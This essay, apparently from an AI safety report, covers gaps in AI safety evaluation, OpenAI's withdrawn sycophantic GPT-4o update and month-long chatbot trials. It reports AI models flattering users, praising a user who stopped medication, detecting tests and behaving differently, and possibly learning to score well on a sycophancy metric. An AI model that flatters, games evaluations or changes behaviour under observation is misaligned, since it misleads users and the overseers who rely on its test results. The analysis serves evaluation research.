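One reason is that these effects are not on the list of hazards to test for. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed set of prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, and only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Company frameworks also have short lists. Most that Bengio and colleagues compared concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and a minority add hazards such as discrimination at scale.

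Testing can also miss a hazard that is on the list. One US health-care algorithm selected patients for extra care by using their predicted health-care costs to estimate how ill they were. Kroll, Smart and colleagues point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that its developers were explicitly concerned about bias. But Black patients in the United States have lower health-care costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs.

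This is probably the easiest of the procedure's assumptions to fix, since a wider group could draw up a longer list that would catch more. An economist on the letter tool's review team could have named the harm to the job market, but she would still have needed a way to test for it, and most tests look for harm in a single output. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model answers only once. Every letter in the job market example would pass such a test, and so would every email that takes ten seconds too long to read. Harm can build up gradually even for one user, as *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) points out for systems that carry information between sessions. A flattering reply may look harmless on its own, but a pattern of such replies led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

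Testing parts separately misses harms that arise from how the parts affect each other. For instance, checking the ten employers one at a time would not reveal that a shared model rejects the same applicants everywhere. Something similar can happen inside one model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A developer who tested tone and accuracy separately might have passed the models on both.

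Conditions also change after release. Fixed data sets make up 89% of the benchmarks, but people keep changing what they ask and how much they trust the answers. The bank in the loan example changed its customers' default rates, so a test on the old data would soon have been out of date. Boeing made a related mistake with the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two fatal crashes followed.

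The people who use a product may differ from those the testers had in mind. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes organising tests by users' stage of development, because evaluators can run every type of test and still leave out a whole age group. Test results are also harder to apply to real use because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models are increasingly likely to detect a test and behave differently during it.

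Finally, developers mostly study their own users. In the job market, the person harmed may be an applicant who has never used the letter tool. Her loss could even look like a benefit of the tool in an A/B test, because the test would compare the tool's users with the applicants they displaced. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that fall on third parties or are hard to trace. Developers may therefore not use better methods even when they exist.

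### Effects too small to see

Even when a harm falls on users and somebody has named it, a test may be too small to find it. Suppose that 0.10% of a chatbot's users would have a mental health crisis in any given year, and that a new version raises this to 0.15%. To detect the rise, the developer gives the new version to one randomly chosen group and the old version to another. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which they call the test's power. The number of users needed in each group is then

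n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here, n is about 78,000 users per group, or 156,000 in all. On average, 78 people in the old version's group would have a crisis and 117 in the new version's, so the finding would rest on a difference of 39 people.

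In a product with 100 million users, the same rise would mean 50,000 more people in crisis every year. The test needs much larger groups as the effect shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

| Rate rises from 0.10% to | Users needed per group | Extra cases among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 23,500 | 100,000 |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 50,000 |
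| 0.12% | 431,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 10,000 |

Tests before release are usually far smaller. If red-teamers hold 1,000 conversations with a system that causes harm in 0.15% of them, they have a 22% chance of seeing no harm. At a rate of 0.10%, the chance is 37%. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence of which of the two systems they tested.

Testing more hazards separately either makes false alarms more likely or requires more users. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless product has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The developer can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, but each group then needs about 149,000 users instead of 78,000.

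A large company can easily find that many users, but it would also have to know which of them had a crisis, and many crises never appear in its logs. It would have to follow them for a year, by which time it would probably have replaced the model. Outside researchers and small developers have the same difficulties and also have too few users.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers encountered most of these problems long before AI developers did. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. She argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components interact in ways their designers did not expect. Making each component more reliable would not prevent such an accident.

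In her method, systems-theoretic process analysis, analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and work backwards to the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and what information each controller receives, and look for points where a reasonable decision, or the lack of one, would create a hazard.

In the software project whose reviewer can check 50 bug reports a day, the loss might be an attack through a bug that somebody had already reported, and the hazard is a backlog that delays genuine reports. The reviewer sees the backlog but cannot control how many reports arrive. The company that makes the report-writing tool could limit them, but it knows nothing about the queue. Testing the tool's reports one at a time would never reveal this gap. Once analysts have drawn the map, a fairly obvious remedy is for the project to publish the length of its queue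 and for tool makers to hold back weaker reports when it is long.

Kroll and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI. They argue that developers too often treat good scores on benchmarks for bias, toxicity or alignment as proof that a whole product is safe, when those scores describe only a component.

Much of their evidence concerns organisations. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but NASA and its contractor, under pressure, overrode the warnings. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. In both cases insiders had found the danger, but their organisations did not act on it.

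They are also sceptical of some popular remedies. If a hospital asks a nurse to check a chatbot's recommendations, she may take the blame for an error she lacked the information to catch. Appointing an official critic achieves little unless that person can affect decisions.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that the structure of a system can make failures coincide, as happens with employers' mistakes when they share a model. They therefore reject the popular Swiss cheese model of safety, which they say treats failures as random. In that model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Bengio and colleagues use it to explain why AI needs several layers of safeguards, but they acknowledge that layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks.

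*Unsafe at any AUC* argues persuasively for system safety, but its evidence is historical. Kroll and colleagues started from disasters and looked for what preceded them, so their examples cannot show how many organisations rush their work and suppress bad news without causing a disaster. Most of the disasters were also sudden, and each involved an identifiable organisation that investigators could question, whereas no organisation operates the labour market. Leveson's method starts from losses that somebody has named, so it still requires foresight. Its main advantage for second-order harms is that it makes analysts ask who will respond to a system and what those people will know.

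*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes AI's effects on social, economic and political structures in system safety assessment, but reports that such audits are uncommon.

### What do evaluators test?

Weidinger and colleagues used system safety to build a three-layer evaluation framework. Capability evaluation covers the model and the system's other technical parts, human interaction evaluation covers people's experience of using the system, and systemic impact evaluation covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

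For misinformation, a capability test would measure how often a model states falsehoods. An interaction study would test whether people believe them, which may depend on how clearly the product labels AI-written text. A systemic study might examine whether the public's trust in the media has changed. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues add that an effect too small to detect in individual interactions may become visible at the systemic layer, although so will everything else that affects trust in the media.

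*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that moves from abstract tests to studies of particular settings, then to long studies across many sites. In its example, an organisation might infer from test scores that generative AI would save time, but observers in a workplace found that it created extra work for employees.

By October 2023, evaluators had focused heavily on the first layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of the evaluations their team reviewed tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that covered more than 200 evaluations up to December 2023, found the same imbalance.

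Some imbalance is natural, because a benchmark is much cheaper to produce than a field study, and one good study of a labour market could be worth many benchmarks. But Rauh and colleagues also found no evaluations at all for several social and ethical risks. They argue that tests without context can measure only what someone has already anticipated, and give evaluators little basis for judging what counts as good performance in the real world.

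*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) covers AI more broadly, drawing 791 measures from 257 computing papers on ethical principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs, with some measures counted more than once. The interaction share is much higher than the earlier 9.1%, but 81 of the 201 interaction measures concern users' trust, and measuring trust does not by itself show whether a system has harmed users.

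Rismani and colleagues assigned 205 measures to "social system" harm, and all of them concern either how well people can understand a system or how much energy and other resources it uses. None covers cultural, economic or political harm. They also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. The paper appeared in October 2025, but its database search stopped at August 2023, so it mostly describes research from before the spread of chatbots.

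A more recent study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap probably exists because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects.

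The decline in developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs is harder to explain away. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Even this study of social impact left out effects on inequality, labour and trust, because those effects depend on how people deploy a model. Neither this study nor the review by Yu and colleagues repeats the three-layer breakdown, so we can't tell from either whether the 5.3% has grown.

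Weidinger and Isaac give model developers the main responsibility for capability tests and the companies that build applications the main responsibility for interaction studies. They assign the evaluation of systemic impact to outsiders such as governments and other public bodies. That makes sense for judging effects on a whole society, but systemic impact has the fewest tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have limited access to data on how the systems are used.

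## How did a ChatGPT update pass its tests and still have to be withdrawn?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had reviewed the update in several ways before release. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes each review and shows outsiders in unusual detail how a developer decides that a model is ready.

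The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon began posting examples of sycophantic replies. The software developer Simon Willison collected one in which the model called a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius. Some replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one in which the model told a user it was proud of them after they claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. These examples show that the model could reply this way, but not how often it did, because people post the most striking replies and may have been trying to provoke them.

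Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI made a stopgap change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It replaced an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid flattery. Willison notes that OpenAI later ruled out the old wording as the cause of the problem, although many people had blamed it. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

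### What each review found

OpenAI started with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts to test things like mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

Staff who know the company's behaviour guidelines well also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees said the team had set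 up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI's experts had identified the hazard before launch, and the failure was in how the company handled their warning.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users. Testers also checked the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Neither kind of test was likely to catch ordinary flattery, because someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan is not malicious and may not raise a topic that sounds high-stakes.

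Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to come back to it daily than to the other candidate versions.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. It therefore had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease, and it went with the test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

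Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the choice easy to understand. He estimates that a review like this produces hundreds of signals, and AI researchers are paid to improve measurable scores. When nearly all the scores look good, researchers may be tempted to assume that they cover everything important.

### How separate improvements combined

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and each has a weight that sets how much it counts.

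The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

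An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the combined reward signals score an honest answer 5 points above a flattering one. Three proposed changes would each reduce that lead by 2 points. The honest answer stays ahead by 3 points with any one change and by 1 point with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 1 point. Because training favours the higher-scoring answer, the model now learns to flatter, although engineers who tested each change separately would have seen it remain honest.

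This resembles an emergent harm, but OpenAI also reviewed the combined model, so the interaction between the changes doesn't explain why the company released it, though it can explain how the model became sycophantic. A sycophancy test on the finished model could have caught the behaviour, but it wouldn't have shown which change was responsible.

OpenAI's explanation is also tentative. The company called it an early assessment, and its post does not report results from removing one change at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. If that alone made the model sycophantic, the interaction between the changes mattered less than OpenAI suggested.

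### Why users' approval was misleading

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it. A model trained to earn approval will probably get more of it in an A/B test, even if its answers are no better, so the test was not an independent check on the training.

Users are also poor judges of praise for their own ideas. Lambert cites researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. Someone rating feedback on another person's business plan would have less reason to enjoy the praise.

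Users also give their approval quickly, while the harm from bad advice may take months to appear or may fall on someone else. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Researchers have since found that users' preferences can shift over four weeks, and that users often give higher ratings to conversations that risk disempowering them.

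Another weakness of A/B tests is that they compare a new version only with the current one. If every update is slightly more flattering and slightly more popular than the last, each one will pass, and no single test will show how far the model has drifted. Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o. After the rollback, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of these was the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

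The rollback therefore removed the most obvious version of the problem and left a milder one in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine ended up in hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was available for only about four days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. A count of cases also doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

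Some well-informed people suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees and blames an error in training and evaluation. He says the people who train models' behaviour at leading companies are not thinking about user retention. But OpenAI's product team was thinking about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Both accounts can be true, because a company that chooses between versions partly by how often people come back can end up with a flattering one without anybody intending it.

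### Was it an ordinary gap in testing?

The update's sycophancy was largely testable, and checking for one hazard at a time could have caught it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy, but the company did not test for it before release. It would not have had to invent a test, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets. A single answer can be enough to reveal the problem, as the one about the plan for selling excrement shows.

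A sycophancy test alone would not have settled whether to release the update, though. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the results would have shown. Sycophancy can depend on small differences in how a user words a question, as Fortune (2025) reports, so a fixed set of prompts might miss some of it. Somebody also has to decide in advance how much sycophancy is too much. Without such a limit, OpenAI, which overruled its own testers because the other results looked good, could have disregarded a mediocre sycophancy score for the same reason.

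The episode is good evidence for two narrower points, that changes which look safe separately can fail together and that a measure of approval can improve while the model gets worse. It is much weaker evidence about harms to markets or professions. Even for individual users, a test that finds flattery in a model's answers does not measure how months of flattery affect their judgement or friendships.

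### What OpenAI changed

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

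In August, OpenAI published figures on sycophancy in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. On a fixed set of prompts chosen because they might draw out sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

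This is a substantial improvement, and the A/B result is useful because it comes from real conversations. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, the model may have partly learned to score well, just as its predecessor had learned to please users. The comparison was with the version of GPT-4o in use that summer, so it does not show whether the test would have stopped the April update.

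GPT-5 had a gap of its own. When OpenAI released it, the company had no finished tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot or for its responses to users with signs of psychosis or mania. It built both tests that autumn and ran them on the August model as well as on an October update. The scores, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), are the share of responses that complied with company policy:

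| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The contrast exaggerates the improvement in everyday use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. But the company could not have seen these weaknesses in its August test results, because these tests did not yet exist.

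OpenAI then made both tests part of its review before each release. It also began using A/B tests to measure how often models gave bad responses in sensitive conversations, instead of relying on user satisfaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warned that these estimates were very uncertain, because such responses are rare and the tests are small. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October model. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would investigate. The next model had better results, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

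By May 2026, OpenAI was also testing its models in long conversations with simulated users, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The model's replies can change the course of such a conversation, so these tests may reveal problems that build up gradually.

OpenAI still has to decide what to do when its tests disagree. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the model it released in August 2026 broke company policy in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the June version of its predecessor, a statistically significant difference. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during online testing, and it launched the model while promising to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025 because the online test measured harmful responses rather than user approval, though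 the test may have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next major model improved on this one in all three kinds of simulated conversation.

Sycophancy has become harder to track. The GPT-5.1 addendum and the safety sections of the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant cards give no separate score for it, and the August 2026 card has no section on it. OpenAI may well still test for it internally, but outsiders cannot tell from these cards whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

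### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users objected. In announcing the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) explains that these users wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company says their feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Warmth differs from flattery, but the two may be hard to separate. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, models trained to sound warm became more likely to endorse false beliefs.

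OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT daily, that could have been several hundred thousand people. Developers could still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

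## What do trials that follow users for weeks show?

The tests that OpenAI added after withdrawing its sycophantic update score a model's answers. To learn how those answers affect daily users, researchers have to follow people over time, and several teams have now done so for three to five weeks. They found that a chatbot's manner can change how attached users feel to it, but has little effect on their loneliness or mental health. In separate studies of skills, people learned less when AI did the work for them. There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

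### Measuring people as well as answers

Most safety tests assess only the model's reply. They also treat all users alike, although a lonely teenager and a tax lawyer ask different things, and models adjust their answers to what they infer about the user. An interactive evaluation follows the exchange over many turns or days and measures its effect on the user.

Evaluators make three main decisions when designing such an evaluation. First, they choose a realistic scenario, including what the user wants and how much of the work the model does, because someone who hands over a whole report faces different risks from someone who asks for comments on a draft. Second, they choose what to measure in people, such as beliefs, mood or decisions, and specify how the model's behaviour might affect it. Third, they choose between live participants, logs of real conversations and simulated users. Live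 participants make a controlled experiment possible but are expensive. Logs are realistic, but evaluators can rarely identify causes from them. Simulated users are cheap but may not behave as people do.

Developers need not bear the cost of a long trial for every new model. Once an experiment has tied a behaviour to an effect on people, they can test new models for that behaviour alone.

### A month with a warmer or cooler chatbot

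Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that try to befriend their users. They recruited 3,534 UK adults for two trials in the spring of 2025. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

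The researchers needed a way to make the same chatbot more or less friendly by a known amount. They could have written instructions telling it to be warm, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. Instead, they used a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

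h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. A positive λ makes the model show more of the chosen trait, a negative λ makes it show less, and a λ of zero leaves its behavior unchanged.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. In one, the model sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming personal experiences or showing interest in the user's life. The other was formal and detached. The researchers trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the detached one less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. They then applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, at five settings of λ from −1 to +1.

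In simulated conversations, a request such as "act more like a tool" shifted the warmth of models that relied on written instructions by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points. In a preliminary study, 297 people noticed the differences in warmth, and the replies stayed coherent. However, the steering vector also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trials used. The trials therefore cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

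Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal problems or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. The table compares participants in the four-week trial who had a warm model (λ above zero) with those who had a cool one (λ below zero). All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average gap, warm minus cool | Change over four weeks |
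|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship later | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

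Because the gap in the first row shrinks over time, a developer that asked users to compare the models on the first day would overestimate how much they would prefer the warm one after a month. The habituation that Kirk and colleagues describe, in which a pleasure fades with repetition, explains only about half of the change. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, but ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19, so people were also getting used to a chatbot they had at first found dull. The warm models were still ahead after twenty sessions, so a longer A/B test would still have favoured them.

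More warmth was not always better. Pharmacologists plot a dose-response curve to see how an effect changes with the amount of a drug, and Kirk and colleagues did the same with λ. They fitted curves of the form

rating = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

If only b mattered, each extra unit of warmth would add the same amount to the rating. For engagement and attachment, b was positive while c and d were negative, so the curve rose and then bent down. Of the five settings, +0.5 did best. People liked the warmest model less, perhaps because it seems odd for a machine to claim it has lived through things.

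The researchers also had an AI grader score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28, which puts commercial chatbots fairly near the most appealing setting. The comparison is rough because it uses single replies to place very different models on a scale built from one of them.

### Did people become dependent?

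Kirk and colleagues argue that "liking" and "wanting" diverged. People found the warm chatbot less engaging as the weeks passed, yet they felt sadder when their conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Researchers have seen a similar pattern in addiction, where people keep pursuing a drug they enjoy less and less.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of it came in the last week. Participants were asked each week whether they felt sad that that week's conversations were over, but in the last week they were also about to lose the chatbot for good, so the question no longer meant the same thing. In a final behavioural test, participants learned that the servers would be shut down and could either leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so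 were about twice as high as after a single session. But participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cool ones.

The researchers also labelled 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their sadness at parting rose. Warm models increased this share by about 4 percentage points, or one additional person for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cool one. Having a warm model and discussing personal matters, rather than having a cool model and discussing policy, added one person in every 11. The label depends only on the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose liking and sadness changed only slightly, and the 23% is not an estimate of how many had a clinical problem.

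The trial found almost no effect on emotional or social health. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cool groups was 0.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Warm models lifted people's mood slightly just after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

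That is a precise result by the standards of psychology, and it counts against both a large average harm from warmth and a large average benefit. But an effect inside the interval could still matter in a widely used product. Suppose emotional health follows a normal curve and a warmer chatbot lowers everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of people below the level that used to mark the worst-off 1% would rise to about 1.14%. Among 100 million users, that is about 140,000 more people. Detecting so small a rise directly would require samples as large as those calculated earlier.

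The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than warmth. People who spent the month discussing their own problems ended it with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal group missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, because its emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while the policy group's was better. The comparison with the single-session group was not randomised. People who have talked about their worries every day for a month may also simply report more of them on questionnaires.

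These trials randomised people only between chatbots or between topics, so they can measure the effects of a chatbot's warmth but not whether using any chatbot for a month is better or worse than using none.

### When people choose their own dose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks more worrying. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

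The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But participants could talk for longer than the required five minutes, and those who did had worse outcomes on all four measures. The associations were small.

The trial cannot show that heavy use does harm, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers decided at random who got a voice and who discussed what, so any difference between those groups would have had a fairly clear cause. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, and 200 of the 1,000 people in a trial go through a break-up in the second week. Those 200 talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of six, and they end the month lonelier than everyone else. Heavy users are then lonelier on average because of their break-ups.

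Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not solve this, because the break-ups came later. The chatbot could even have comforted those 200 people and left them less lonely than they would have been without it, and the data would look much the same.

To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise it. They could cap one group at five minutes a day, encourage another to talk for thirty, and compare the groups as assigned, regardless of how long each person actually talked. Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's warmth but kept conversations short in every group, so their trial does not test the effect of heavy use either.

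### A chatbot or a crossword

A smaller trial did include people who used no AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

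The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support after the first and second weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third. With about 78 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.45 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nine times the largest effect on emotional health within the larger trial's interval, so this trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

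Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the chatbot group. People who wanted more social contact at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships, which they mostly thought was good. The researchers propose that the chatbot influences people's relationships with other humans because they see it as humanlike.

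This finding has the same weakness as the one about heavy use, because nobody randomised how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People who saw it as humanlike showed no significant difference on the separate questionnaire about social health. Even among the people playing word games, those who attributed more of a mind to the games reported a greater social effect from them, which suggests that some participants gave higher ratings to everything.

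Four weeks after the trial, 62% of follow-up survey respondents from the word-game group had kept playing, while only 22% of those from the chatbot group had kept talking to Replika. This is a useful check on the larger trial, in which people with warm models said they were more likely to seek AI companionship later, because people may not act on such intentions. However, the Replika participants had not sought out a companion, and someone who downloads the app because they are lonely may find it harder to give up.

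### Do people lose skills or fail to learn them?

Researchers can measure skills with exams and medical records instead of asking people how they feel. They have to take the AI away before testing, because a score achieved with its help is weak evidence of what the person can do alone.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics over four sessions. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their usual materials, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving the answer. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary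 chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

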